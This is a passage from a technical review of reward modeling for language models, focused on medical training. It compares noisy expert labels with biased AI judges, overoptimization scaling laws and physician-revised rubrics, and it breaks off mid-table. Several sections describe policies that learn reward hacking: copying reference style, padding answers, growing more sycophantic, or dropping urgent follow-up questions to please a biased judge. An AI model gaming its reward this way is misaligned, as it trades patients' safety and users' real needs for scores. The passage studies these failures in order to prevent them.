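A reward model trained on the randomly erring judge's labels can become more accurate than the judge, and with enough data it could rank nearly all new pairs correctly, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one on both urgent and non-urgent cases. A reward model trained on the other judge's labels would still rank about 90% of new pairs correctly, but it would get almost every urgent one wrong.

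This assumes that the reward model can distinguish urgent cases from routine ones. If it can't, and the same qualities make an answer better in both, the 100 errors act like 10% random noise and the correct labels outweigh them. A more capable reward model is more likely to learn the pattern, so it may reproduce the judge's fault more closely.

A test with enough urgent cases would distinguish these two reward models, but a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality.

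One reason is that benchmarks don't use the policy's own answers, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. In the experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, correlated negatively with how well the policy turned out. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set was a much better predictor.

### How training finds overrated answers

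The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If each score is the answer's true quality plus some error, the winner will usually be a good answer whose score was also raised by error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculated how much of the gain is real. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed,

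real share of the gain = Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the error has half as much variance as quality, one third of the apparent gain comes from the error. The true quality of the chosen answers still rises, but more slowly than their scores.

In their experiments, however, quality eventually fell. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs, most of which they used to train other reward models, nearly all of them much smaller. They then optimized policies against these models and checked the results with the original one. As optimization went on, the original model's scores rose and then declined. For best-of-N sampling, the curve was

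R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain in true quality, d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines, which is called overoptimization. At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero.

The labels in these experiments contained no errors, because the model that supplied them also defined true quality. Overoptimization can therefore happen without bad labels, since a reward model trained on a limited number of pairs makes enough mistakes to cause it. More labels reduced overoptimization, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than chance.

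Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of labels limits the gain. With M labels and a limit K on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, they found

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Developers can therefore let the policy move further as they collect more labels, but the benefit grows very slowly. Going from 3,000 labels to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues found that the formula fitted well in tests with up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter model. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some of the tests, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Their tests used no human labels and selected among ready-made answers instead of running full reinforcement learning.

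The same pattern held when 33.6% of the labels contradicted the large model's own ranking. Those contradictions were random and most common when two answers had similar scores, so they did little lasting harm. Training on a biased judge's labels should follow the same law, but the gain would be in the judge's reward rather than the clinicians'.

Training can also amplify a bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that light optimization makes this behavior more common if answers that show it earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. The effect is small if the policy almost never showed the behavior before optimization. The result holds for any trait of an answer, including its length.

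The seizure question shows how large the effect can be. Training a policy to maximize r − τ × KL ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller τ weakens the KL penalty, which makes optimization stronger. The table shows how often the policy would write the short answer after training if it started out writing the short and long answers equally often.

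| Source of labels | Score difference in favor of the short answer | τ = 1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.80 | 69% | 98% | over 99% |
| Clinicians, 20% of labels flipped at random | 0.46 | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| Judge with the length bias | −0.40 | 40% | 12% | 2% |

Stronger optimization makes up for the margin the reward model loses to random label errors, but when the labels come from the biased judge, it turns a 60–40 preference for the long answer into a policy that almost never asks for the missing facts.

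The medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues shows a similar process in an actual training run. With the weak grader, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak grader's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they did not indicate when to stop training. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score kept improving.

Rubrics can introduce bias even when the grading is accurate. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. This imbalance may explain why their policy became more thorough but less accurate even with the stronger grader.

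### When correct labels teach style

A reward can go wrong even if every label is correct. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. To save on expert labels, developers often take a dataset's reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers are usually shorter and more structured than the model's, so the two differ in style as well as in medical content.

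A simple reward model gives weight to any feature that regularly differs between preferred and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues describe the fitting as a logistic regression on those differences. The answers in nearly every pair differ in style, while the medical error may be a single word, such as "left" instead of "right".

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues found that a model trained on these pairs with DPO learned to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones and copied the length of the references, but its medical accuracy did not improve correspondingly. They call this stylistic reward hacking. On open-ended questions from SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, the model's accuracy was 47.5% before training and 47.8% after.

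They then built pairs in which both answers had the same style and differed only in the decisive words.

| How the pairs were built | SLAKE, all questions | VQA-RAD, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against the model's own answer | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both in the style of the references | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both in the style of the model | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Matching the style helped on both datasets, by anywhere from less than one percentage point to seven. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, so these figures also depend on a machine judge. Still, the experiment shows that human-written answers can mislead a model without anyone making a mistake, if developers pair them carelessly with machine-written ones.

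Matching the answers should also protect against a biased judge. If the judge has a length bias but both answers are the same length, b(A) − b(B) is zero, and the judge has to choose based on something other than length.

### A noisy expert or a biased judge

With a fixed budget, developers can buy a few expert labels that scatter around the right value or many machine labels that cluster around a slightly wrong one. For a given kind of case, the expected squared error in the estimated margin is roughly

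- v / n for n expert labels
- b² + v / m for m machine labels

where b is now the judge's bias on that margin and v is about 4.5 for margins like the ones above. Buying more labels shrinks v/n and v/m but leaves b² unchanged. Suppose an expert label costs $2 and a machine label $0.06, so that one expert label costs as much as 33 machine labels. If the true margin is 0.8, experts become the better purchase at these points:

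| Judge's bias | Expert labels needed per kind of case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 450 | $900 |
| 0.3 | about 50 | $100 |
| 1.2 | about 4 | $8 |

Below these numbers, the judge gives a more accurate estimate for the same money. Medical questions vary so much that even several thousand expert labels may include only a handful for each kind of case, which favors a judge with a small bias.

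Ranking two answers correctly is often more important than estimating the exact margin between them. For $10, one can buy five expert labels on a pair of this kind, and most of the five would favor the better answer 82% of the time. The same money buys about 165 machine labels. If these have a bias of 0.3 toward the worse answer, most of them would still favor the better one more than 99% of the time, because the bias is smaller than the margin of 0.8. With a bias of 1.2, which exceeds the margin, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

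Which cases the judge gets wrong also matters. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates the choice between noisy human labels and a consistent "teacher" that weights the answers' 20 features slightly wrongly. With the bias set to 1 on the simulation's scale, the teacher would rank about 7% of pairs in the wrong order, however many labels it supplied. Most of these pairs would contain answers of similar quality, so choosing the worse one would do little harm. The judge that fails on urgent cases has a similar error rate of 10%, but its errors could be fatal.

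These comparisons assume that the experts share no bias and that the size of the judge's bias is known, though developers need some expert labels to measure it. The comparisons also assume that the bias stays the same as the policy's answers change during training. But if the judge's preference for an answer rises by 0.3 with 100 extra words and keeps rising at that rate, 300 extra words raise it by 0.9, which outweighs the clinicians' margin of 0.8. A judge that ranked the original answers correctly would then reward the policy for padding a worse answer.

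## General comparisons of human and AI feedback

Whether people or machines supply better labels depends on how noisy the people are and how biased the machine is, so the theory of label error can't settle the question. Lee and colleagues ran the best-known trial comparing policies trained on each kind of label. In an earlier project, Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a policy on a mixture of human and AI labels but did not compare the two.

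### Summaries and dialogue

Lee and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, to give helpful replies in a conversation and to give harmless ones. For human labels, they used about 92,000 comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had already collected and more than 40,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for each kind of dialogue. For the RLAIF policies, Google's PaLM 2 L relabeled the same pairs. All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model.

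Human raters then ranked the policies' answers without ties. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmful or harmless. Three raters assessed each of about 2,000 items. The table shows how often they preferred one policy to another, before and after adjusting for answer length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
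| RLAIF over the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Before the adjustment, RLAIF and RLHF did not differ significantly on either task. They may still differ, since even a comparison based on 500 items has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Raters judged 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. But this measure ignores usefulness. A reply that declined to discuss a first seizure would probably count as harmless, even if it delayed care and hurt the patient.

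The RLHF policies also relied partly on machine judgment. Training produces many saved versions of a policy, and Lee and colleagues chose which one to evaluate using a language model's judgments and a manual check of a dozen examples.

They also trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 74% for human labels alone. This doesn't show that the AI labels were useless, because by the growth law that Aouad and colleagues found, doubling 92,000 labels would raise the gain by only about 3% even if the new labels were as good as the old ones. AI labels might add more where human labels are scarce, as in medicine.

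### The length confound

The RLAIF and RLHF policies wrote summaries averaging 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. A rater may prefer a longer summary because it covers more of the post, or because it looks more thorough.

To separate length from quality, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate how often each policy would win if the lengths were equal. RLAIF's win rate against the starting model fell from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. More than half of each policy's apparent improvement over an even split was therefore associated with length.

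Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment for length is imperfect. It assumes that the regression captures the effect of length correctly, and it may remove real quality when extra words contain useful information. It barely changes the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, because their summaries were about equally long. However, if the labelers, the LLM judge and the final raters all favor longer summaries, RLAIF and RLHF can tie partly because both learned to satisfy that preference. In medicine, a shared bias like this would make a biased judge look as good as an expert.

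### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that people can prefer a policy's answers even as fewer of those answers meet their needs. They used GPT-3.5 to label answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, and trained a 13-billion-parameter policy. Human evaluators checked 500 labeled pairs in each main category. GPT-3.5's labels were right for 78% of pairs on open questions, but only 56% on math problems and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 tended to favor detail and style over correctness.

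To improve the labels on math and multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the standard answers and had it check each response's final answer first. A correct response then always beat a wrong one, and two wrong responses counted as a tie. Label accuracy rose to 80% on math and 82% on multiple choice. Their method, hybrid RLAIF (HRLAIF), also included extra training on harmful requests.

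An outside team of about 20 annotators judged answers to 240 Chinese prompts without knowing which model had written them. They compared each policy's answers with the starting model's and separately marked whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and effective.

| Policy | Preference over the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 62.9% |
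| Basic AI labels | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Hybrid AI labels | 56.9% | 65.0% |

In one example, the prompt was a request for the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The starting model gave it correctly. The policy trained on basic AI labels added a long, inaccurate commentary on the poem, so the annotators marked its answer unsatisfactory.

The number of satisfactory answers fell by 11 out of 240, which could be due to chance. But the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, math and coding also fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps with basic labels, while it held steady with hybrid labels. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its error rates don't apply to current judges. The mismatch between preference and correctness is harder to dismiss, because Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar one in medical training with newer models.

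Labeling the nine answers to one prompt cost ¥0.32 with the basic method and ¥0.35 with the hybrid one. Li and colleagues estimate that human labels would cost about ¥150, although their rate of ¥6.3 for each of the 36 possible pairs comes to ¥227. Even at the lower figure, human labels would cost at least 400 times as much.

The experiment did not include a policy trained on human labels, so it can't show that people would have done better. It does suggest that better AI labels can prevent some of the damage. However, the method needs questions with a known correct answer, such as those on a medical exam, and a request for advice after a first seizure often has no such answer.

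### When label agreement fails to predict the policy

Lee and colleagues found that RLAIF did about as well as RLHF on summaries and helpful dialogue, even though its reward models were less accurate. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels matched 79.3% of new human choices, and the one trained on AI labels matched 74.2%. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%.

Replacing PaLM 2 L with the much smaller PaLM 2 XS as the labeler lowered agreement with human labels on summaries from 78.0% to 62.7%. The policy trained with the smaller labeler beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the larger one. In another experiment, a better prompt raised agreement only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but raters preferred the resulting policy to the one trained with the other prompt 59% of the time. They did so even though the preferred policy's reward model matched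 human choices less often.

Even the 78% figure looks better than it should, because it covers only pairs on which the human labeler was highly confident. Lee and colleagues compare it with the 73% to 77% agreement among people, which covers the whole dataset.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) studied agreement in a simpler setting, where a simulated figure learned to stand, walk or run. Their synthetic labeler was the simulator's formula for scoring movement, not a language model. The human label for each pair of videos was the majority choice of 50 online participants.

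The table shows the results after the first round of labels, when people and the formula had judged the same videos. A performance of 1 matches that of a policy trained directly on the formula.

| Task | Labels that matched | Performance with human labels | Performance with synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |

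The two policies performed most alike on running, the task where the human and synthetic labels agreed least. Three tasks are too few to establish a trend, but this one shows that quite different labels can produce similar policies. The policy trained on human labels also did better on all three tasks, even though the formula that scored the policies had also produced the synthetic labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties, which were common in the human labels and absent from the synthetic ones. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal medical answers may similarly record a difference that the clinician doesn't see.

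By the end of training, synthetic labels had overtaken human labels. After the last round of labels, the policies trained on human labels averaged 0.61 for standing, 0.80 for walking and 0.53 for running, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for those trained on synthetic labels. One policy that was supposed to walk had learned to run. Over the same period, agreement among the participants rose from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45. They may have agreed on the obvious differences but missed the small ones that remained. Clinicians could have the same trouble once a policy's remaining mistakes are subtle.

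Discarding disputed pairs did not reliably help. In a test after the first round, training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than training on 100 random pairs for standing and walking, but slightly better results for running. A medical developer who keeps only unanimous labels may therefore lose useful information.

### Human checks on machine labels

Many developers now combine human and machine labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs, mostly with answers written by language models, and used 26 million of them to train reward models. Human-verified labels guided the machine labeling in several steps:

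1. Annotators verified a set of pairs, using search engines and language models where needed. These became the "gold" labels.
2. A reward model learned from machine-made "silver" labels, and the researchers tested it on the gold ones.
3. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, a search found up to eight similar pairs in the unverified pool.
4. Several language models labeled these new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.
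5. The researchers repeated the process for eight rounds, then used the best reward model and another trained only on gold labels to help filter or relabel millions of further pairs without human involvement.

Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The team's trained annotators, who numbered fewer than 20 and included some of the paper's authors, spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair.

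Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the value of the human work in two experiments on the first round. The scores are averages over benchmarks that check whether a reward model picks the better answer.

| Experiment | Who checked the training pairs | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| People or machines | Language models alone | +0.1 |
| People or machines | Human annotators | +2.3 |
| Help for annotators | People who saw only the conversation and answers | +0.4 |
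| Help for annotators | People who also had machine-written notes on what to look for | +1.1 |
| Help for annotators | People with notes, search engines and language models | +3.2 |

The experiments support careful, assisted checking more than human judgment as such. People's advantage over machines came from annotators who could look things up and use a language model but made the final decision themselves. Annotators without help gained only 0.4 points, less than the 0.6 points by which the sets of pairs in that experiment could differ anyway.

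The benefit of human guidance grew over further rounds. After eight rounds, the score was 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. When the researchers reversed labels that seemed wrong instead of discarding them, the scores were 83.0 and 74.5.

These comparisons evaluate only the reward model and don't show how much better a policy would become. Most of the benchmarks' labels were also made by machines or automatic procedures. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial questions and discarded pairs they could not decide. For pairs that only a specialist could judge, Liu, Zeng and colleagues considered language models with search tools the only practical alternative to paying experts. In medicine, these are often the pairs a developer would hire a clinician to judge.

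### Comparisons from 2026

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares original human labels for general dialogue with labels from a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. Four people recruited on a campus judged the policies trained on these labels. With DPO, one policy trained on the probe's labels lost to its human-label counterpart in 61% of comparisons and won 22%. With a related method called IPO, the probe's labels did better than the human ones. The human evaluation was small, but it suggests that the training method can affect which source of labels works better.

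*LLMAdBench* (2026) examines which ad placements in AI answers people prefer. An open 8-billion-parameter model was the weakest judge before training, but after training on human comparisons, it predicted people's choices significantly better than frontier models given only instructions. The human labels contained a pattern that the frontier models did not reliably infer from a prompt. Physicians' scores similarly improved the medical judge PrecepTron.

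The choice of evaluator also affects the size of a reported gain. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four LLM judges favored the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting policy in 13.3%. For non-expert human annotators, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. The annotators declared many more ties, but when they chose a policy, they favored the trained one about as consistently as the LLM judges did. This agreement doesn't show that either group noticed factual errors.

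### From ordinary raters to clinicians

None of the four main studies used medical specialists to judge clinical answers.

| Study | Human labels in training | Machine labels | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | OpenAI's and Anthropic's labelers | PaLM 2 | Human raters, three per item |
| Li and colleagues | None | GPT-3.5 | About 20 outside annotators |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Online participants, 50 per pair | Simulator's formula | The same formula |
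| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | Fewer than 20 trained annotators | Several language models | Mostly benchmarks with machine-made labels |

The raters in Lee and colleagues' trial agreed fairly well with one another (Kendall's W of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is full agreement), but they may have valued different qualities from the people who supplied the human labels. Those labels came from datasets that other companies had collected under their own instructions. Such a mismatch would have reduced RLHF's natural advantage. A medical trial could have the same problem if neurologists labeled the training pairs and general practitioners judged the policy.

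The quality of a preference label depends as much on the task as on the rater. Someone who judges a summary can compare it with the original post, and the prompt for PaLM 2 L listed coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality as the main criteria. Someone who judges advice about a first seizure has to know that a tumor is possible, even if neither answer mentions it. A layperson might well prefer a longer answer that delays the scan. If the LLM judge had the same preference, RLAIF could match RLHF in a trial with lay labelers and raters even though both policies gave unsafe advice.

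These results are also poor evidence that machine labels would fail in medicine. Clinicians' labels contain noise that a consistent machine judge could avoid. Current models know far more medicine than PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5 did, and the annotators who outperformed language models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* had machine help. A fair comparison would give clinicians the same references and tools as the judge, and have other clinicians evaluate the policies trained on each set of labels, using cases where a plausible answer can be dangerous.

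## Medical experiments that varied who supplied the judgment

Four medical projects trained models on judgments from more than one source and compared the results. None simply replaced physicians' preference labels with a machine's, so each tested something narrower than whether synthetic labels make a medical reward worse.

### An early attempt with simulated patients

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, suspected that GPT-4's preferences differed from doctors'. They collected 4,000 points in Chinese medical conversations, each with two possible replies, one from the real doctor and one written by ChatGPT. GPT-4 labeled the pairs in three ways:

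- It picked the better reply directly.
- It scored each reply from 0 to 2 on rules that experts had taken from a flowchart of an outpatient visit. If a reply failed an early step, its scores for later steps counted for only a tenth as much.
- It wrote its own plan for each patient's complaint and picked the reply that fitted the plan better.

Dou and colleagues trained a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set of labels, using direct preference optimization. They then tested the resulting policies much as an OSCE tests students, by having each one question 72 simulated patients for up to five turns. GPT-4 played the patients from detailed scripts and gave information only when asked. People scored the conversations with checklists.

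| Labels used in training | Key symptoms collected | Needed tests recommended | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4's direct choices | 6.6% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Experts' flowchart rules | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4's own plans | 32.1% | 58.6% | 67.5% |

With GPT-4's direct choices, the policy recommended more tests but gathered less information about the patient. For a first seizure, such a policy might recommend an EEG without getting an account of what happened before the patient collapsed. With another starting model, symptom collection fell less, from 15.9% to 14.5%. When GPT-4 applied the flowchart rules instead, symptom collection improved on both models. Changing a machine labeler's instructions can therefore make a large difference to the results.

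The good result for GPT-4's own plans doesn't show that experts' rules are unnecessary. Under its own plans, GPT-4 judged about 60% of the pairs equal and then wrote a new, better reply for each, so the policy trained with those plans learned from different answers as well as different labels. None of the three strategies used preference labels from physicians, and all of the models are long out of date.

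### What changed when physicians relabeled users' choices

Lyu and colleagues began ClinAlign by having physicians label 7,034 pairs of answers, with three labels per pair from a pool of 111. The pairs already had labels from ordinary users, mostly visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models.

The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians picked at random would agree about 70% of the time (55.2% plus a third of 44.8%). Physicians matched the users' labels 60% to 64% of the time. The gap of 6 to 10 percentage points is evidence that clinicians judge differently from laypeople, but it is smaller than the roughly 30% rate at which two physicians would disagree with each other.

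If the physicians were choosing between two answers, 70% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.40, slightly lower than the reported 0.47. They may have had a third option, such as a tie.

### Drafted, revised and distilled rubrics

Lyu and colleagues used these labels to produce three kinds of rubric for the same 7,034 questions, not to train a reward model.

One kind of rubric was GPT-5.1's unrevised draft, which the model wrote to fit the physicians' majority choice. Another was the same draft after physicians had revised and audited it. This took one round for about 75% of the rubrics, two for 15% and three for 9%.

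The remaining kind of rubric came from 119 general principles. To write these, Lyu and colleagues sorted the revised rubrics by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. They then grouped similar criteria, had GPT-5.1 condense each group into a sentence, and had physicians edit the results. For a new question, GPT-5.1 picks the relevant principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into 7 to 20 criteria.

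One principle is that an answer to a possible emergency should explain calmly how serious the situation could be and give the next steps in order. This is close to the sense of urgency that a neurologist might struggle to write into a rubric about a first seizure. Physicians may be able to state more of their judgment when they can look for patterns across thousands of cases.

To compare the rubrics, Lyu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that draws several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Qwen3-32B graded the answers in every run.

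| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics | Medical reasoning | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 39.2 | 13.2 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 39.2 | 50.5 |
| Revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 46.1 | 55.3 |
| Written from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 42.2 | 51.0 |
| Written from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 44.7 | 61.3 |

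HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. The safety and reasoning scores come from another medical test, LLMEval-Med, and the creative writing score comes from a general test, Arena-Hard-v2.

Most of the improvement came from the unrevised drafts. Training on them raised the policy's score by 16.0 points on HealthBench Hard and 6.3 points on HealthBench overall, compared with 17.7 and 10.4 points for training on the rubrics that physicians had revised. Lyu and colleagues write that physician supervision also made safety-critical behavior more consistent, but the policy trained on the revised rubrics scored 3.6 points lower on safety and ethics than the one trained on the drafts.

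These results show how much revision adds after physicians have chosen the better answer. They can't show that GPT-5.1 could have replaced the physicians, because it was told which answer they preferred before it drafted the rubrics. To test that, Lyu and colleagues would have needed another run in which GPT-5.1 chose the better answer itself before drafting the rubric.

They also report only one score for each run, with no confidence intervals or repeated runs. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 4.1-point gap, but repeating the training might change it. The 1.7-point gap on HealthBench Hard and the 0.1-point overall difference between revised rubrics and principles could easily be due to chance.

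Training was also short and usually leveled off within 20 steps. If each step used 64 questions, a 20-step run covered at most 1,280 of the 7,034, so most of the physicians' revisions may never have influenced the policy.

All the tests relied on automatic grading, and no physicians compared the trained policies' answers. The grader used in training also resembled GPT-4.1, which HealthBench uses for grading.

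Creative writing scores rose from 13.2 to more than 50 after training on medical questions alone, so the policies probably learned a general way of writing that automatic judges score highly. Some of the medical improvement may have the same cause, which is another reason for caution.

The policy with the highest safety score learned partly from 16,872 questions that ClinAlign's physicians had never seen. It trained on more questions than the other policies, so the principles may not fully explain its score. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of computation, scores on HealthBench Hard kept rising as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, with the largest gains up to 5,000. This supports spreading physicians' input over many questions, as long as rules derived from one set of cases hold for the next.

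### One set of machine labels against another

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, where two training runs differed only in their labels. However, machines produced both sets of labels.

They used MedCalc-Bench, a dataset in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as one for pneumonia severity. A label here is the correct score, not a preference between two answers. For the original labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and scripts written by the dataset's creators calculated the scores.

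Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the scores with web search and a code tool, without giving it the original labels. They ran it five times on each question and generally kept an answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three matched and a fourth was very close. Gemini could answer "unknown" when the notes lacked the necessary information.

The researchers estimated that at least 27% of the original test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 mistook a hemoglobin reading for an albumin level, producing a value that no patient could have. In another, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice.

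A misread number usually makes one label wrong, but a faulty script can make every label for the same score wrong in the same direction, and a policy trained on those labels can learn the faulty rule. The original labels also included numbers for questions that had no answer, so they rewarded the policy for making up an answer.

Three physicians then calculated the scores for 50 of the cases where the two sets of labels disagreed most, with one physician per case. The recomputed labels matched the physicians' scores in 37 cases (74%), and the original labels matched them in 10 (20%).

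For the training experiment, Ye and colleagues used two copies of Qwen3-8B and the same 4,593 questions in the same order. They trained no reward model and calculated the reward directly from each label:

r = 0.1 × f + 0.9 × c

Here f is 1 if the answer is in a readable format, and c is 1 if the answer is within 5% of the label. Otherwise each is 0.

| Test | Original labels | Recomputed labels |
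|---|---|---|
| 50 cases that physicians calculated | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases graded against the recomputed labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both policies had started at 28% on the physicians' cases. Ye and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points for the final gap of 13.5 points, which is too narrow to include the uncertainty from having only 50 cases. The interval evidently reflects how much accuracy varied among versions of the policies saved late in training. The gap amounts to about seven cases, all from a group chosen because the labels disagreed.

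The larger test supports the same conclusion, but it is biased toward the policy trained on recomputed labels because it scores answers against labels made by the same process. That policy also did better across nine combinations of training settings. On three other medical tests, including revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, its advantage averaged only 0.9 percentage points.

The policy trained on the original labels also improved on the physicians' cases, from 28% to 38.4%, even though those labels were right in only 20% of these cases. It probably learned sound methods from the many correct labels in the training set, as the theory of label error predicts.

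The experiment is good evidence that better labels produce a better policy when questions have a correct answer. It can't show whether physicians' labels would have done better than Gemini's, because neither policy was trained on physicians' labels. Agreement among five runs also does little to guard against Gemini's biases.

Even calculated scores don't always have one correct value. The physicians pointed out that some patients' notes covered several weeks and didn't make clear which day the score should describe. Rules also change. To compare methadone with other opioids, clinicians following older US guidance multiplied daily doses above 60 mg by 12, but the current guidance uses 4.7. A label based on one defensible rule can therefore differ from the score of a physician who follows another.

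### A reward model tested on its own pipeline's benchmark

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, divided the work between physicians and machines in yet another way.

| Part of the dataset | Source |
|---|---|
| About 52,000 training questions | Nine public medical datasets |
| Answers | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Rubrics | Gemini 3 Pro, with instructions and corrected examples from experts |
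| Label for each criterion | GPT-4.1 |
| 795 test cases | The same process, followed by physicians' review |

Medical professionals corrected the rubrics in batches of 500, and Gemini received the corrected rubrics as examples for the next batch. Eventually, 96.4% of its rubrics passed expert review. GPT-4.1's labels matched experts' verdicts 93.2% of the time.

Geng and colleagues leave it unclear whether GPT-4.1's remaining errors leaned toward strictness or leniency. They classify 64% of them as false positives, defined as acceptable answers that GPT-4.1 marked as violations. That would make GPT-4.1 too strict, yet they describe the pattern as leniency. Many of the errors clustered around medical definitions, disclaimers and information about risk, so they were at least partly systematic.

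The rubrics separate basic quality, extra merits such as empathy, and safety violations. Between two answers, the one with fewer violations always wins. Basic quality decides if the violations are equal, and extra merits break any remaining tie. During training, the reward for an answer is

r = clip(S₁ + αS₂, 0, 1 + β) − λS₃

S₁ is the score for basic quality (at most 1), S₂ is the number of extra merits, and S₃ is the number of violations. The constant α sets the value of each merit, and "clip" keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + β. The penalty λ is at least 1 + β, so a single violation cancels even a perfect score. If β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, an otherwise perfect answer with one violation gets a reward of 0, while a mediocre but safe answer might get 0.5.

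In one ProMedical example, someone asks about a partner's prenatal test results. One answer is warm and medically correct but claims more than 15 years of experience reading such reports. People might prefer it because it sounds authoritative, but it loses under ProMedical's rules because the model has pretended to be a clinician. A rule like this also keeps the reward gap large for dangerous answers, whereas random errors in ordinary preference labels would shrink that gap. The rule works only if the grader notices the violation.

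The trained 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked 86.6% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5. Nearly all of this lead came from safety.

| Kind of criterion | Pairs | ProMedical's reward model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
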